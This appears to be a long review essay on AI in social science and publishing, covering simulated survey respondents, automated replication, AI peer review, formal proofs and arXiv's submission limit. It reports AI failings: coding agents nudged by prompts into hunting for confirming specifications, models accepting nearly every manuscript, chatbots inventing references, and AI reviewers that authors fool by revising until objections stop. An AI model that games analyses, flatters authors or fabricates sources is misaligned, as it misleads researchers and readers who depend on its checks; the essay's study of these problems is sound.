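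In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested how closely respondents simulated by six language models resemble real people, using 100 questions from each of two American surveys. For each real person, they compared the distance to the most similar simulated person with the distance to the most similar other real person. A ratio of 1 means that the simulation represents people as well as a second human sample would, and higher ratios are worse. In the main tests the models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A program that drew each answer at random from the real answers to that question, ignoring all other questions, beat every model on both surveys, scoring 1.16 and 1.25. The program had access to the human data, which a researcher trying to replace a survey would not have. Stronger models narrowed the gap, but none matched a standard statistical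 method that also used the links between pairs of questions.

Accuracy also varies between groups. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Lam and colleagues cite an earlier Singaporean study in which simulations worked best for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles and much worse for Malays aged 35 to 44. Simulations may therefore be least accurate for the people whom ordinary surveys already struggle to reach. Asking the model directly what percentage of a group would give each answer may improve accuracy. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models are better at describing a group's opinions than at answering as its members.

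### Pilot studies and new questions

Few of these researchers recommend replacing people altogether. Lam and colleagues would use simulations to generate hypotheses and test the wording of questions, and others use them for pilot studies. A researcher with forty possible questions and money for ten could test all forty on a simulation, then ask people the ten most promising. The simulation's mistakes would have a limited effect, because the published result would be based on human answers.

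That is the best case for simulated respondents, but the lack of variety in their answers weakens it. Researchers often use pilot studies to decide how many people to survey. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference between two groups on the euthanasia question, a researcher needs about 630 people per group if the standard deviation is 3.17. The simulated figure of 1.05 would suggest about 70, and a study of that size would probably miss the difference. A researcher who used the simulation to look for divisive topics would also drop benefits fraud, even though Singaporeans disagree about it. Simulations are safer for finding confusing wording than for choosing which questions to ask.

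Critics object that a model trained on past answers cannot reveal new ones. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with an option selected for them in advance. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the classic result was in the model's training data. Models can still predict something about answers to new questions, since the twins' answers correlated at least slightly with people's on 157 of the 164 outcomes. But opinion also changes in response to events that happen after a model is trained, so a model trained in 2019 could only have guessed what people would think of lockdowns.

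Researchers can check a simulation only against human answers, so they know least about its accuracy on new questions, where they would most like to use it. The check is less reliable when language models wrote some of the supposedly human answers, because a simulation will then match those answers better without representing people any better.

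## Automated replication, review and proof checking

Researchers rarely checked published results even before AI tools arrived, and the optimists' strongest argument is that AI can now do it cheaply. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) attributes this to incentives, since everyone benefits from a verified result but the person who verifies it spends their own time, struggles to publish the outcome and takes a professional risk. Checking by hand is also labour-intensive. *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli's argument for machine-audited science, notes that Many Labs, a well-known psychology project, replicated fewer than 30 studies over several years. Brodeur (2026), in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, needed 375 co-authors to check 110 articles.

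Several groups have built AI systems to do some of this work. The systems check anything from single numbers in a table to the merit of a whole paper, and they are most dependable when the task is narrow.

### Rerunning hundreds of studies

The automated workflow that Xu and Yang ran on 384 political science studies has the narrowest task. The studies appeared in the field's three leading journals between 2010 and 2025, and the workflow handles each article in the same way:

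1. It finds and downloads the replication package, the data and code that the article's authors deposited in a public archive.
2. It fixes practical problems, such as file paths that exist only on an author's computer, and runs all the code.
3. It reads every coefficient in the article's main regression tables, rounds the code's results to the same number of decimal places and looks for exact matches.

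Claude coordinates these steps and decides how to handle error messages, but conventional programs do all the calculations. The same version of the workflow therefore always gets the same numbers from the same package, unlike the agents that analysed the immigration data. An article with usable materials typically takes less than ten minutes.

The workflow reproduced every coefficient it looked for in 237 of the 384 articles. Of the other 147, 109 had no replication package and 24 relied on restricted data. Among the 251 articles with usable materials, 94.4 per cent passed. When Xu and Yang weighted the sample to represent everything the journals had published, the pass rate rose from 29.6 per cent before the journals adopted transparency rules in 2015 and 2016 to 79.8 per cent afterwards. They credit the rules, especially the requirement that somebody run the code before publication. AI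 could check the articles at low cost only because the journals had already required authors to share their data.

Xu and Yang also used the system on a harder case, a 2017 article in which Miguel Rueda asked whether larger polling stations reduce vote buying in Colombia. Places with large and small stations differ in many other ways, so Rueda used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. His instrument was the maximum station size set by the election authorities. Xu and Yang's fixed diagnostic template is a list of tests that researchers chose in advance for all instrumental-variable studies, including how strongly the instrument affects the cause and whether the result depends on a single municipality. The workflow processed Rueda's article in under four minutes and matched 31 of 35 coefficients. The other four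 needed survey data that the public package did not include.

In the first version of their paper, Xu and Yang reported that the workflow completed this job unaided for 87 per cent of 92 studies. It failed only where an archive was no longer available. The instrumental estimates were typically three times as large as estimates from ordinary regression. The gap was wider where instruments were weak, except in studies whose instruments came from experiments. A weak instrument magnifies any violation of the assumption that it affects the outcome only through the treatment, so the pattern suggests that many of the non-experimental estimates are too large. An earlier project that found the same pattern in 67 studies took about four years, while the workflow analysed the larger set in days. Fast checking can therefore expose a weakness across a literature that would be hard to prove in any one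 article.

The 94.4 per cent pass rate comes from a limited test. The workflow ignores figures and descriptive tables. It also does not compare standard errors, so an article could pass even if it reported the wrong statistical significance. Xu and Yang say that human-led replication remains indispensable for judging a study's design, measurements and causal assumptions.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

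Rerunning an author's code cannot reveal whether the code does what the article describes, but having an agent write new code might. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild the analysis code for 48 social science papers. The three best agents produced coefficients that had the same sign as the originals more than 85 per cent of the time and fell within the 95 per cent confidence intervals more than 70 per cent of the time.

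People had already verified that all 48 papers were reproducible, so the mismatches mostly reflect the agents' mistakes or vague descriptions in the papers. A journal that treated every mismatch as a warning sign would raise false alarms for as many as three coefficients in ten.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) compares AI reanalyses with human ones and warns that an AI may land closer to the published result because it follows the paper's analysis more narrowly, not because it is more accurate. An AI that does this is less useful as a checker, since it may repeat the author's questionable choices instead of questioning them.

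Until recently, people were much better than AI at reproducing published results. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), teams working without AI reproduced 94 per cent of results, teams helped by ChatGPT 91 per cent, and AI-led teams 37 per cent. The teams without AI also found more of the major coding errors. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer systems, Claude Code and Codex, can reproduce a large share of published findings from the original data and code. But subtle changes in the prompt could push the agents to search for specifications that confirmed a hypothesis, which is a serious fault in a checker.

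### Project APE's tournament

Project APE, the University of Zurich's attempt to automate policy research, tries to check both whether a paper is good and whether its numbers are right. According to the Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code does the research and writing, while eleven other models from seven companies rank ideas, audit the code and act as referees. The system scans the code for invented data and repeats the analysis. A paper that fails these tests starts the tournament with extra losses on its record.

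In the tournament, a Google model reads two papers without being told which one a person wrote, and picks the better one. It then judges the same pair in the opposite order, because language models can favour whichever text comes first. The lab chose a judge that was not made by Claude's developer so that the model would not favour its own work.

In February, AI papers won 3.5 per cent of their matches against human ones, according to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, analysed the standings in April, when the tournament included 981 AI papers and 41 human ones. The average Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess, was 1,263 for the AI papers and 1,743 for the human ones. On the usual chess scale, a player who trails by 480 points can expect to win about 6 per cent of the time:

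1 / (1 + 10^(480/400)) ≈ 0.06

The comparison is harsh because the human papers come from leading economics journals, which few papers reach. Most policies never get a rigorous evaluation, so even a mediocre evaluation could be useful if its result were correct. The tournament cannot establish whether it is, because the judge assesses how convincing a paper looks and the integrity checks cover its data and code, but nobody checks whether the policy had the reported effect.

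Zampa also found that AI papers did better on crowded topics, measured by the number of similar abstracts in the economics literature. Human papers showed no such pattern. Either the system writes better papers about familiar subjects, as Farrell's argument about genres would predict, or the judge prefers familiar subjects. Zampa leans towards the first explanation, because a biased judge should also favour human papers on familiar subjects, but 41 human papers are too few to be sure.

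### Refine and the value of a second reader

The economists Yann Calvó López and Ben Golub built Refine to help researchers find mistakes in their own drafts. It uses hours of computing time on one manuscript, comparing the tables with the text, following proofs line by line and checking that the results support the claims in the abstract. Hall reports that when the financial economist John Cochrane gave it his 80-page booklet on inflation, it found a sign error in the solution to a differential equation. Cochrane ranked its comments with the best referee reports he had ever received.

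This testimony is impressive, but it comes from one author about one manuscript, and a list of the errors a tool found doesn't show what it missed. A paper's text and tables can also agree with each other and both be wrong. Refine should be good at catching an abstract that overstates a result, but it would probably struggle to notice that a survey question measured the wrong thing.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) evaluates similar systems using 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the journals' own referee reports. Three AI models reviewed the original manuscripts and could read the supplementary files and run the code. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms on whether each was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The ratings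 did not rely on whether the reviewer had recommended publication.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best human reviewers but spent less of their reviews on trivia. Some of that advantage probably comes from the instructions, which limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while people could also list typos and small requests. Two scientists who rated the significance of the same criticism agreed only 60 per cent of the time. Still, about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82 per cent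 of those correct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. There is already a strong case for authors to use such a tool to improve their drafts.

### Reviewing 22,977 papers in a day

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the largest conferences in computer science. Submissions doubled to more than 30,000 for its 2026 meeting, and the organisers needed a committee of over 28,000 people to handle them. They also gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the AI reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

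The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64 per cent of them, against 43 per cent for a model simply asked to review the paper. The rate was highest for errors of correctness, at 76 per cent, and lowest for errors of significance, such as exaggerated contributions, at 45 per cent. The stage that looked for errors of significance had found 53 per cent of them, so the final review left out some that the system had already found.

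A survey of authors and committee members drew 5,834 responses. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for spotting technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues and making technical errors. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. Only 575 of the responses came from authors describing an AI review, so the survey may overrepresent people with strong views. The AI reviews seem to have had a small effect on decisions, as 14 per cent of the committee members who responded said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

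### How AI reviewers fail

An AI reviewer that gives useful comments may still be a bad judge of what to publish. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. The 137 manuscripts may not have been typical of those submissions, so the two-thirds figure is hard to interpret, but a reviewer that accepts almost everything is useless as a filter. Verma connects the leniency to training that rewards models for being caring and tolerant.

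*Just Ask the Model* compares GPT-5 Pro's ratings of economics and social science papers with those of paid experts. On several criteria, the model agreed with the experts almost as closely as they agreed with one another. But its ratings fell within a narrow range, and it found only some of the problems the experts raised.

Human reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, sent about a tenth of their submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. But disagreement can be useful, because different people notice different things. Kim and colleagues found that two human reviewers of the same paper rarely made the same criticism (about 3 per cent of pairs matched), whereas two AI reviewers did so more often (21 per cent). Three AI reviewers together discussed 83 per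 cent of the passages and figures that the human reviewers criticised, but made only 46 per cent of the humans' criticisms. The AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms mostly came from not knowing the conventions of a specialised field, losing track of long documents and exaggerating minor faults.

Replacing one human reviewer with an AI hardly reduced the variety of criticism, but replacing the whole panel would reduce it considerably. The small loss from a single replacement supports AAAI's choice to add one AI review to a human panel.

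Some authors also try to get past AI reviewers, and a July 2026 article in the magazine *Science News* was titled *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya 2026). One reason they are easy to fool is that anyone can run a public AI model on a draft as often as they like and revise until the objections stop, whether or not the flaw has gone. With human referees, an author usually doesn't know who will review the paper and gets one attempt. If thousands of journals rely on a few models, a trick that works on one submission may work everywhere. Some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors would tailor papers to AI reviewers at the expense of the science. The problem is much smaller when authors use AI to check a draft before submission, since they gain nothing by fooling a tool that they use to find their own mistakes.

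### AI checking AI

Even if every author were honest, AI checkers could share the faults of the AI systems they check. In *AI All The Way Down*, Argyle, Busby and Gubler compare the problem to the story in which the world rests on a tortoise, which rests on another tortoise, and so on. If one AI system writes a literature review and a second grades it, somebody still has to show that the grader is reliable. If a third AI system does that, its reliability has to be shown too.

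A language model's work is harder to check than a calculator's. Everyone agrees on the right answer to a sum and can work it out for themselves, but people don't agree on what makes a literature review complete or a simulated conversation realistic. A language model also gives no warning when it has done a task badly. Argyle and colleagues add that academics tend to trust AI tools more blindly than they trust their own research assistants.

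A second AI checker helps less when it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose 1,000 papers each contain one serious error, and an AI checker catches 80 per cent of them, leaving 200. If a second checker also catches 80 per cent and its blind spots are unrelated to the first one's, only 40 errors remain. If the two have identical blind spots, all 200 remain, and readers will trust those papers more because they passed twice. Real systems fall somewhere in between. Hall saw a small example of shared blind spots when several AI reviewers all failed to notice that elections were missing from Claude Code's paper.

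Using models from different companies helps only partly. In the immigration experiment, the choices Claude Code and Codex made were more similar to each other than to those people made, and the overlapping criticisms in Kim's study came from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had built separately. Project APE's choice of judge therefore protects against favouritism better than against mistakes that models share. The AAAI test has a similar weakness, because one language model planted the errors and another decided whether the review had caught them. The errors a model plants may be the kind that models detect most easily.

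Argyle and colleagues accept some uses of AI to judge AI, and have used AI judges themselves. They want researchers to test each use against a concrete standard set beforehand, and whole fields to agree on such standards over time. Xu and Yang already have such a standard, because they can check whether the code reproduces the published coefficient. Kim and colleagues created one from human judgements, which took more than four hours for each assessment of a paper. They used a language model to decide whether two criticisms were the same, because there were 65,704 pairs, but first they tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled, and it agreed with people on 93 per cent. A small sample carefully labelled by people can support a large amount of automated work in this way, as long as the sample resembles the rest.

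### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, the chain of checks can end with a computer program. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) conclude in *Research with AI Agents* that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion they defined beforehand, and a formal proof is the purest example.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. In Lean, each of these steps must rest on a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. Anyone can run the kernel, and it checks proofs the same way whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote them. People still need to confirm that the theorem,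 as written in Lean, means what they think it means, but the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. For decades the fastest known methods needed about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that about *n*√(log *n*) steps are enough and that no method can do better, in the standard model where an algorithm only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. For a million measurements, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, although constant factors that the formula ignores could cancel the saving in practice. Andreas Maier reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) that the result has a machine-checked Lean proof, so a critic who distrusts OpenAI or cannot follow the argument can still establish that it is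 correct.

Other results rely on human checkers. On 23 November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. It always finishes in time proportional to the size of the network, which settled a question that had been open for decades. They wrote that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. Lean's kernel could have done the verifying but not the simplifying, which makes it possible for other people to understand the algorithm and build on it.

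### Why a claim about society has no proof checker

Suppose a paper claims that universal vote-by-mail raises turnout by two points. Software can determine whether the regression produces that estimate, but someone has to look up when each California county switched to confirm that the spreadsheet has the right dates. Determining whether turnout would have risen anyway is harder still, because no one can observe the same elections without the switch.

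In an instrumental variable design, a claim can be wrong even if every number is correct. In an invented version of the Colombian study, areas where the legal limit is 100 voters higher have polling stations 50 voters larger and 10 fewer reports of vote buying. If the limit affects vote buying only through station size, each extra voter prevents 10 / 50 = 0.2 reports. But suppose the authorities allow higher limits in cities, where better policing would prevent 6 of those 10 reports whatever the size of the stations. Then larger stations prevent only 4, and each extra voter prevents 4 / 50 = 0.08 reports. Both explanations fit the data exactly. Xu and Yang point out that with one instrument and one supposed cause, nobody can test the key assumption directly. A program that has only the dataset cannot choose between 0.2 and 0.08, however capable it is.

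Proofs also start from assumptions, but mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms and write them down in full. The assumptions in a social study are claims about the world, and any of them may be false. A researcher can defend them with knowledge of policing in Colombia, which AI may help to find, but the defence will be an argument with evidence on both sides. Social concepts are also harder to define. Lean has one definition of an even number, but scholars disagree about what counts as an emotional appeal in a politician's speech, an example from Argyle and colleagues. If a researcher leaves the definition to an AI model and gets a surprising result, nobody can tell whether the result is a discovery or comes from an odd definition.

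Some social claims can be tested clearly. An election forecast can be checked against the result, and a randomised experiment rules out many rival explanations because the researcher controls who gets the treatment. Claims about the effects of past policies can rarely be tested in either way. The best available test is to look for the same effect in other places and later years. This requires new data and often new events, and AI cannot make those events happen sooner.

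### More theorems than readers

Even when results are checked reliably, someone still has to read them. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson blogged about an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu that settled a long-standing question about quantum interactive proofs, in which a limited computer questions a powerful one that it cannot trust. Aaronson thought the result would have been one of the top results of 2025, but days after it appeared he had almost forgotten it because so many others had arrived.

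Aaronson follows the field for a living and writes about it for a large audience, so most researchers probably missed more than he did. A mathematician can use a proof checker to confirm that a theorem is true without reading the proof, but she still needs hours to learn why it is true and whether it helps with her own work. Social scientists are worse off, because their checking depends on readers who know the subject well enough to notice what is missing from the data.

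## arXiv's limit on submissions

The physicist Paul Ginsparg built the preprint server arXiv in 1991, and by Physics Today's count it holds nearly 3 million papers. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. AI tools have made papers so quick to write that its moderators cannot keep up. Journals and other preprint servers face the same problem and have tried other remedies, but each remedy burdens honest authors in some way.

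### One look at each paper

arXiv does not send papers to referees. It relies on about 300 volunteer moderators, according to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, and their job is only to keep out work that falls below a minimum standard. Ginsparg calls this "career review". Singh (2025), who studies how AI changes everyday scientific work, describes a moderator skimming ten to fifteen abstracts a day for signs that the author knew the field. A paper that declared Einstein wrong without dealing with earlier work on the subject would fail. Most papers went through.

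Moderators can no longer judge a paper by a quick look if a language model wrote it. Ginsparg told Singh that the abstract and even single paragraphs of such a paper can look reasonable, and that moderators find the missing steps only by trying to follow the logic. Ginsparg became alarmed on a hike, when his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. There was no theory, but in under five minutes the chatbot wrote a complete paper with figures and references and recommended submitting it to arXiv from a university email address.

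### Rules against careless papers

arXiv first restricted the papers that were easiest to generate. Since 31 October 2025 it has taken literature surveys and position papers (which argue for a view) in computer science only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted them. In January 2026 it stopped treating a university email address as enough for new authors, who now need an endorsement from an established one. Both rules keep out some good work. A careful survey of a fast-moving field loses value while it waits for referees, and a talented newcomer who knows nobody in the field has to find someone to vouch for them.

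In May, Thomas Dietterich, who then chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Dietterich's examples were references to papers that do not exist, a chatbot's leftover offer to change a summary, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers. A section chair must confirm each case, and authors can appeal. As The Next Web points out, the rule does not require anyone to guess whether AI wrote a paragraph. But it does not screen out fluent papers that cite real references and contribute nothing.

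### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are the easiest of these signs to count. A language model asked for sources may make up a convincing title, credit it to real researchers and add a likely year. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, looked for such references in 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The papers dated from January 2023 to February 2026, and the audit had four steps:

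1. The researchers extracted 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed database gives each article.
2. Software looked up the article with that number and compared its details with those in the reference.
3. Where the two did not match, filters removed formatting faults, and a language model removed references that only shortened or garbled a real title.
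4. The researchers searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other large databases, and counted a reference as invented if none of them contained it.

The researchers found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 the rate had risen to one paper in 458, and over the opening seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries, and the researchers estimate from this that 91 per cent of the references they identified as invented were in fact invented.

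Most of the affected papers had only one or two fake references, but CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a 2025 article on urinary surgery in which 60 per cent of the 30 references checked were invented. The audit could not establish the cause. Some of the papers look like the work of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, but the steep rise began in 2024, when the first papers written with chatbots would have reached print.

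The true rate is probably much higher, because this method could catch an invented paper only if the reference carried a PubMed number that belonged to something else. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study whose authors include Ginsparg, looked for every academic title cited in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, with or without a number. Some references had always been impossible to find because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured that background rate before chatbots spread and attributed any later rise to language models. By August 2025 the rise amounted to 0.27 per cent of references in PubMed Central, about twenty times the rate of roughly 0.013 per cent implied by the *Lancet* figures for late 2025. Zhao's estimate would be too high if references had become harder to match for some other reason,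 but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Zhao and colleagues also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, these contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted papers, but the researchers estimate that 78.8 per cent of invented references still got past arXiv's moderators. When journals published bioRxiv preprints, 85.3 per cent of the untraceable references were still in the published article. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

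These numbers make the one-year ban hard to enforce. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, says in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that thousands of arXiv manuscripts a year would qualify for the ban, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If they punish only a few, authors have little reason to change. The ban would also fall heavily on beginners. ArXiv papers with untraceable references had senior authors who had published 62 per cent less than those on comparable papers. Most of these papers had only a few false references among many real ones. Their authors were in many cases probably careless with work they had really done, which is a smaller fault than selling fake papers but carries the same penalty.

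### Two papers a month

The submission limit that began in October applies to everyone. The official announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), explains that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast people can write papers, and that moderators used to deal individually with the few who went far beyond it.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
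| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 17,271 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the limit | 42,152 |

Submissions doubled in the eight years after 2016, growing about 10 per cent a year, and then doubled again in two years. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says in a statement reported by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers, which can delay good papers by days or weeks.

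A paper that moderators reject still counts as one of the two submissions, because they spent time on it. Each paper counts only against the person who submits it, not against co-authors. An older rule still limits each person to three submissions in progress. Boboris calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

The limit did not bring total submissions down. October's 42,152 submissions were a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent, compared with average growth of nearly 4 per cent a month over the previous year. The limit could have slowed growth a little, but one month is too short to tell.

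A simple example suggests why the effect would be small. Suppose 1,000 people submit papers in a month. If 900 of them send one each, 80 send two and 20 send ten, they submit 1,260 papers in total. A limit of two cuts this to 1,100, or by 13 per cent, and saves the moderators more than 13 per cent of their time if the 20 were sending the worst papers. But if each of the 20 finds four co-authors who will submit two papers apiece, the total returns to 1,260. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to divide up their submissions in this way. The limit also doesn't stop people who are new to arXiv from sending one bad paper each, and Ginsparg said in 2025 that most of the surge came from new submitters.

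### Who pays for the limit

The cell biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv has tied how fast science enters the public record to how much time its volunteers can spare. Scientists who use agents and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, she writes, and the most productive of them will reach the limit first. She thinks preprint servers should welcome small and unfinished results, such as a single figure with its data or an experiment that found nothing, because other laboratories may be able to use them. In its announcement, arXiv instead lists thin papers among the problems and asks for complete, polished work.

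She also thinks the rule restricts the wrong people. If a few authors cause the trouble, arXiv should restrict those authors. Submissions in its main AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled, yet a geometer gets the same allowance as a machine-learning researcher. A paper mill can avoid the limit by rotating the names on its submissions, but a student posting the chapters of a thesis can't, nor can a lone author with three papers ready for the same conference deadline.

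Cutts, a science journalist, defends the limit. She once used Slowly, a language-learning app that delays each letter according to the distance between the correspondents, and found that she wrote more thoughtfully when she could not send a quick follow-up. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, she distinguishes publication from progress. She suggests that slower publishing might be good for science.

Both of them probably overstate what this limit can do. Two papers a month is 24 a year, far more than most researchers write, and a laboratory with five members who submit can post 120. A limit that high will lead few people to write more thoughtfully, and it does not determine how fast many of them work either. Avasthi's point about fairness is stronger. Restricting only the worst offenders would be fairer, but somebody would have to identify them and hear their appeals, as with the ban. A uniform limit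 needs no such judgement, which is an advantage because arXiv lacks the capacity for it.

Her own remedy is a fast lane for papers that link their claims to raw data, code, version histories and records of what AI did, with machines checking that the statistics follow from the data. Honest authors already produce most of these records. The system would expose papers with no real research behind them, but not competent analyses of questions nobody needed answered, because a coding agent also leaves a complete record of data and code when it runs those. Mathematicians and theoretical physicists may have no data to attach and could end up in the slow lane.

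### SocArXiv's pause on papers about AI

Some preprint servers have gone further than arXiv. OSF Preprints, a general server run by the Center for Open Science, suspended new submissions indefinitely in August 2025. In late 2025, SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, paused submissions about AI for 90 days, including papers that proposed or tested AI models or speculated about the technology's future. It made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted and, case by case, for empirical studies of AI in society, such as its effects on workers in an organisation.

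Moderators can usually tell a paper's subject from its title, so they could apply the rule quickly. But a researcher who had carefully tested a language model had to wait three months or appeal by email, while a dull paper on any other topic could still be posted.

A topic rule would not have settled one of SocArXiv's hardest cases. The paper was coherent but unoriginal, with competent statistics and references that seemed real. By the author's account, AI tools had written the code, searched the literature and drafted nearly all the text, while the author had chosen the question and the theory and checked every claim. A few years earlier the moderators would have accepted such a paper. Their only reason to reject it would have been the use of AI, which they knew about only because the author had told them. SocArXiv cannot check such statements, so a rule against heavy AI use would mainly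 exclude authors who disclose it.

### Slower, worse and more expensive

Journals can ask more of their reviewers and editors than preprint servers can ask of moderators, but journal editors are tired too. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) reports that submissions to some journals in applied linguistics and writing studies have doubled or tripled in a year, and that authors return entire revised manuscripts within an evening.

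The July editorial *AI in scientific publishing*, by *Science* editor-in-chief Holden Thorp, is subtitled "Slower, worse, and more expensive". The subtitle reverses a management slogan, popular at NASA in the 1990s, that technology should make things faster, better and cheaper. Journals have software, much of it built with AI, that looks for plagiarism, altered images and false references. A person must interpret each report and then either raise the matter with the author or reject the paper. Thorp compares this with the factories of Frederick Winslow Taylor's day, where machines raised output and managers used surveillance to make people work harder.

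Thorp gives a milder account in his newsletter piece *Hating and loving AI in 2026*. He writes that the checks are making papers in *Science* better but do not save money, which he knows because he has to ask for the funds. His evidence is therefore good on cost but weaker on "worse", at least for the papers *Science* publishes. Honest authors also wait longer while editors look for other people's mistakes.

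Zhao Bin, an ecologist at Fudan University in Shanghai, published a ten-point reply a week after the editorial, in Huxiu's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026; roughly, "Ten rebuttals of the *Science* editor's recent views on AI"). He blames the evaluation system. He says a new master's student needs three to five years to learn to write a publishable paper, but universities expect students to write one in their first year and publish it in their second. In his view, AI makes it easy to meet a demand that was already unreasonable. He adds that the editorial offers no figures on rejections, fraud or editors' time, that journals like *Science* were slow and expensive before AI, and that Thorp treats the faults of an early technology as permanent. He would let AI do the first screening while people judge originality and ethics.

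Zhao Bin is right about the missing figures, and the pressure to publish does explain much of why authors produce more. But editors cannot change how universities judge students, and they still have to deal with this week's submissions. One of Zhao Bin's examples also supports Thorp's argument. He writes that anyone could spot an AI-written paper three years ago and that it now takes an expert reviewer, which he counts as progress. For a journal, it means that experts have to read papers an assistant could once have rejected.

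### Rejecting papers because they are bad

Kevin Munger has met the same problem as a reviewer. In two months, three reputable journals sent him papers that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-written. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each disclosure was missing or incomplete. The editors told him they would not act, in some cases because the publisher had forbidden them to enforce the rule. Munger (2026) argues in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* that clear rules without enforcement are worse than unclear ones because they give the least scrupulous authors an advantage over honest ones.

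He would be willing to run every article through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and let journals decide what score to accept. Munger thinks it is almost always right about ordinary chatbot prose, though skilled users can fool it. His colleague Drew Dimmery worries that once a detector is built into the system, it will stay in use even as it becomes less accurate.

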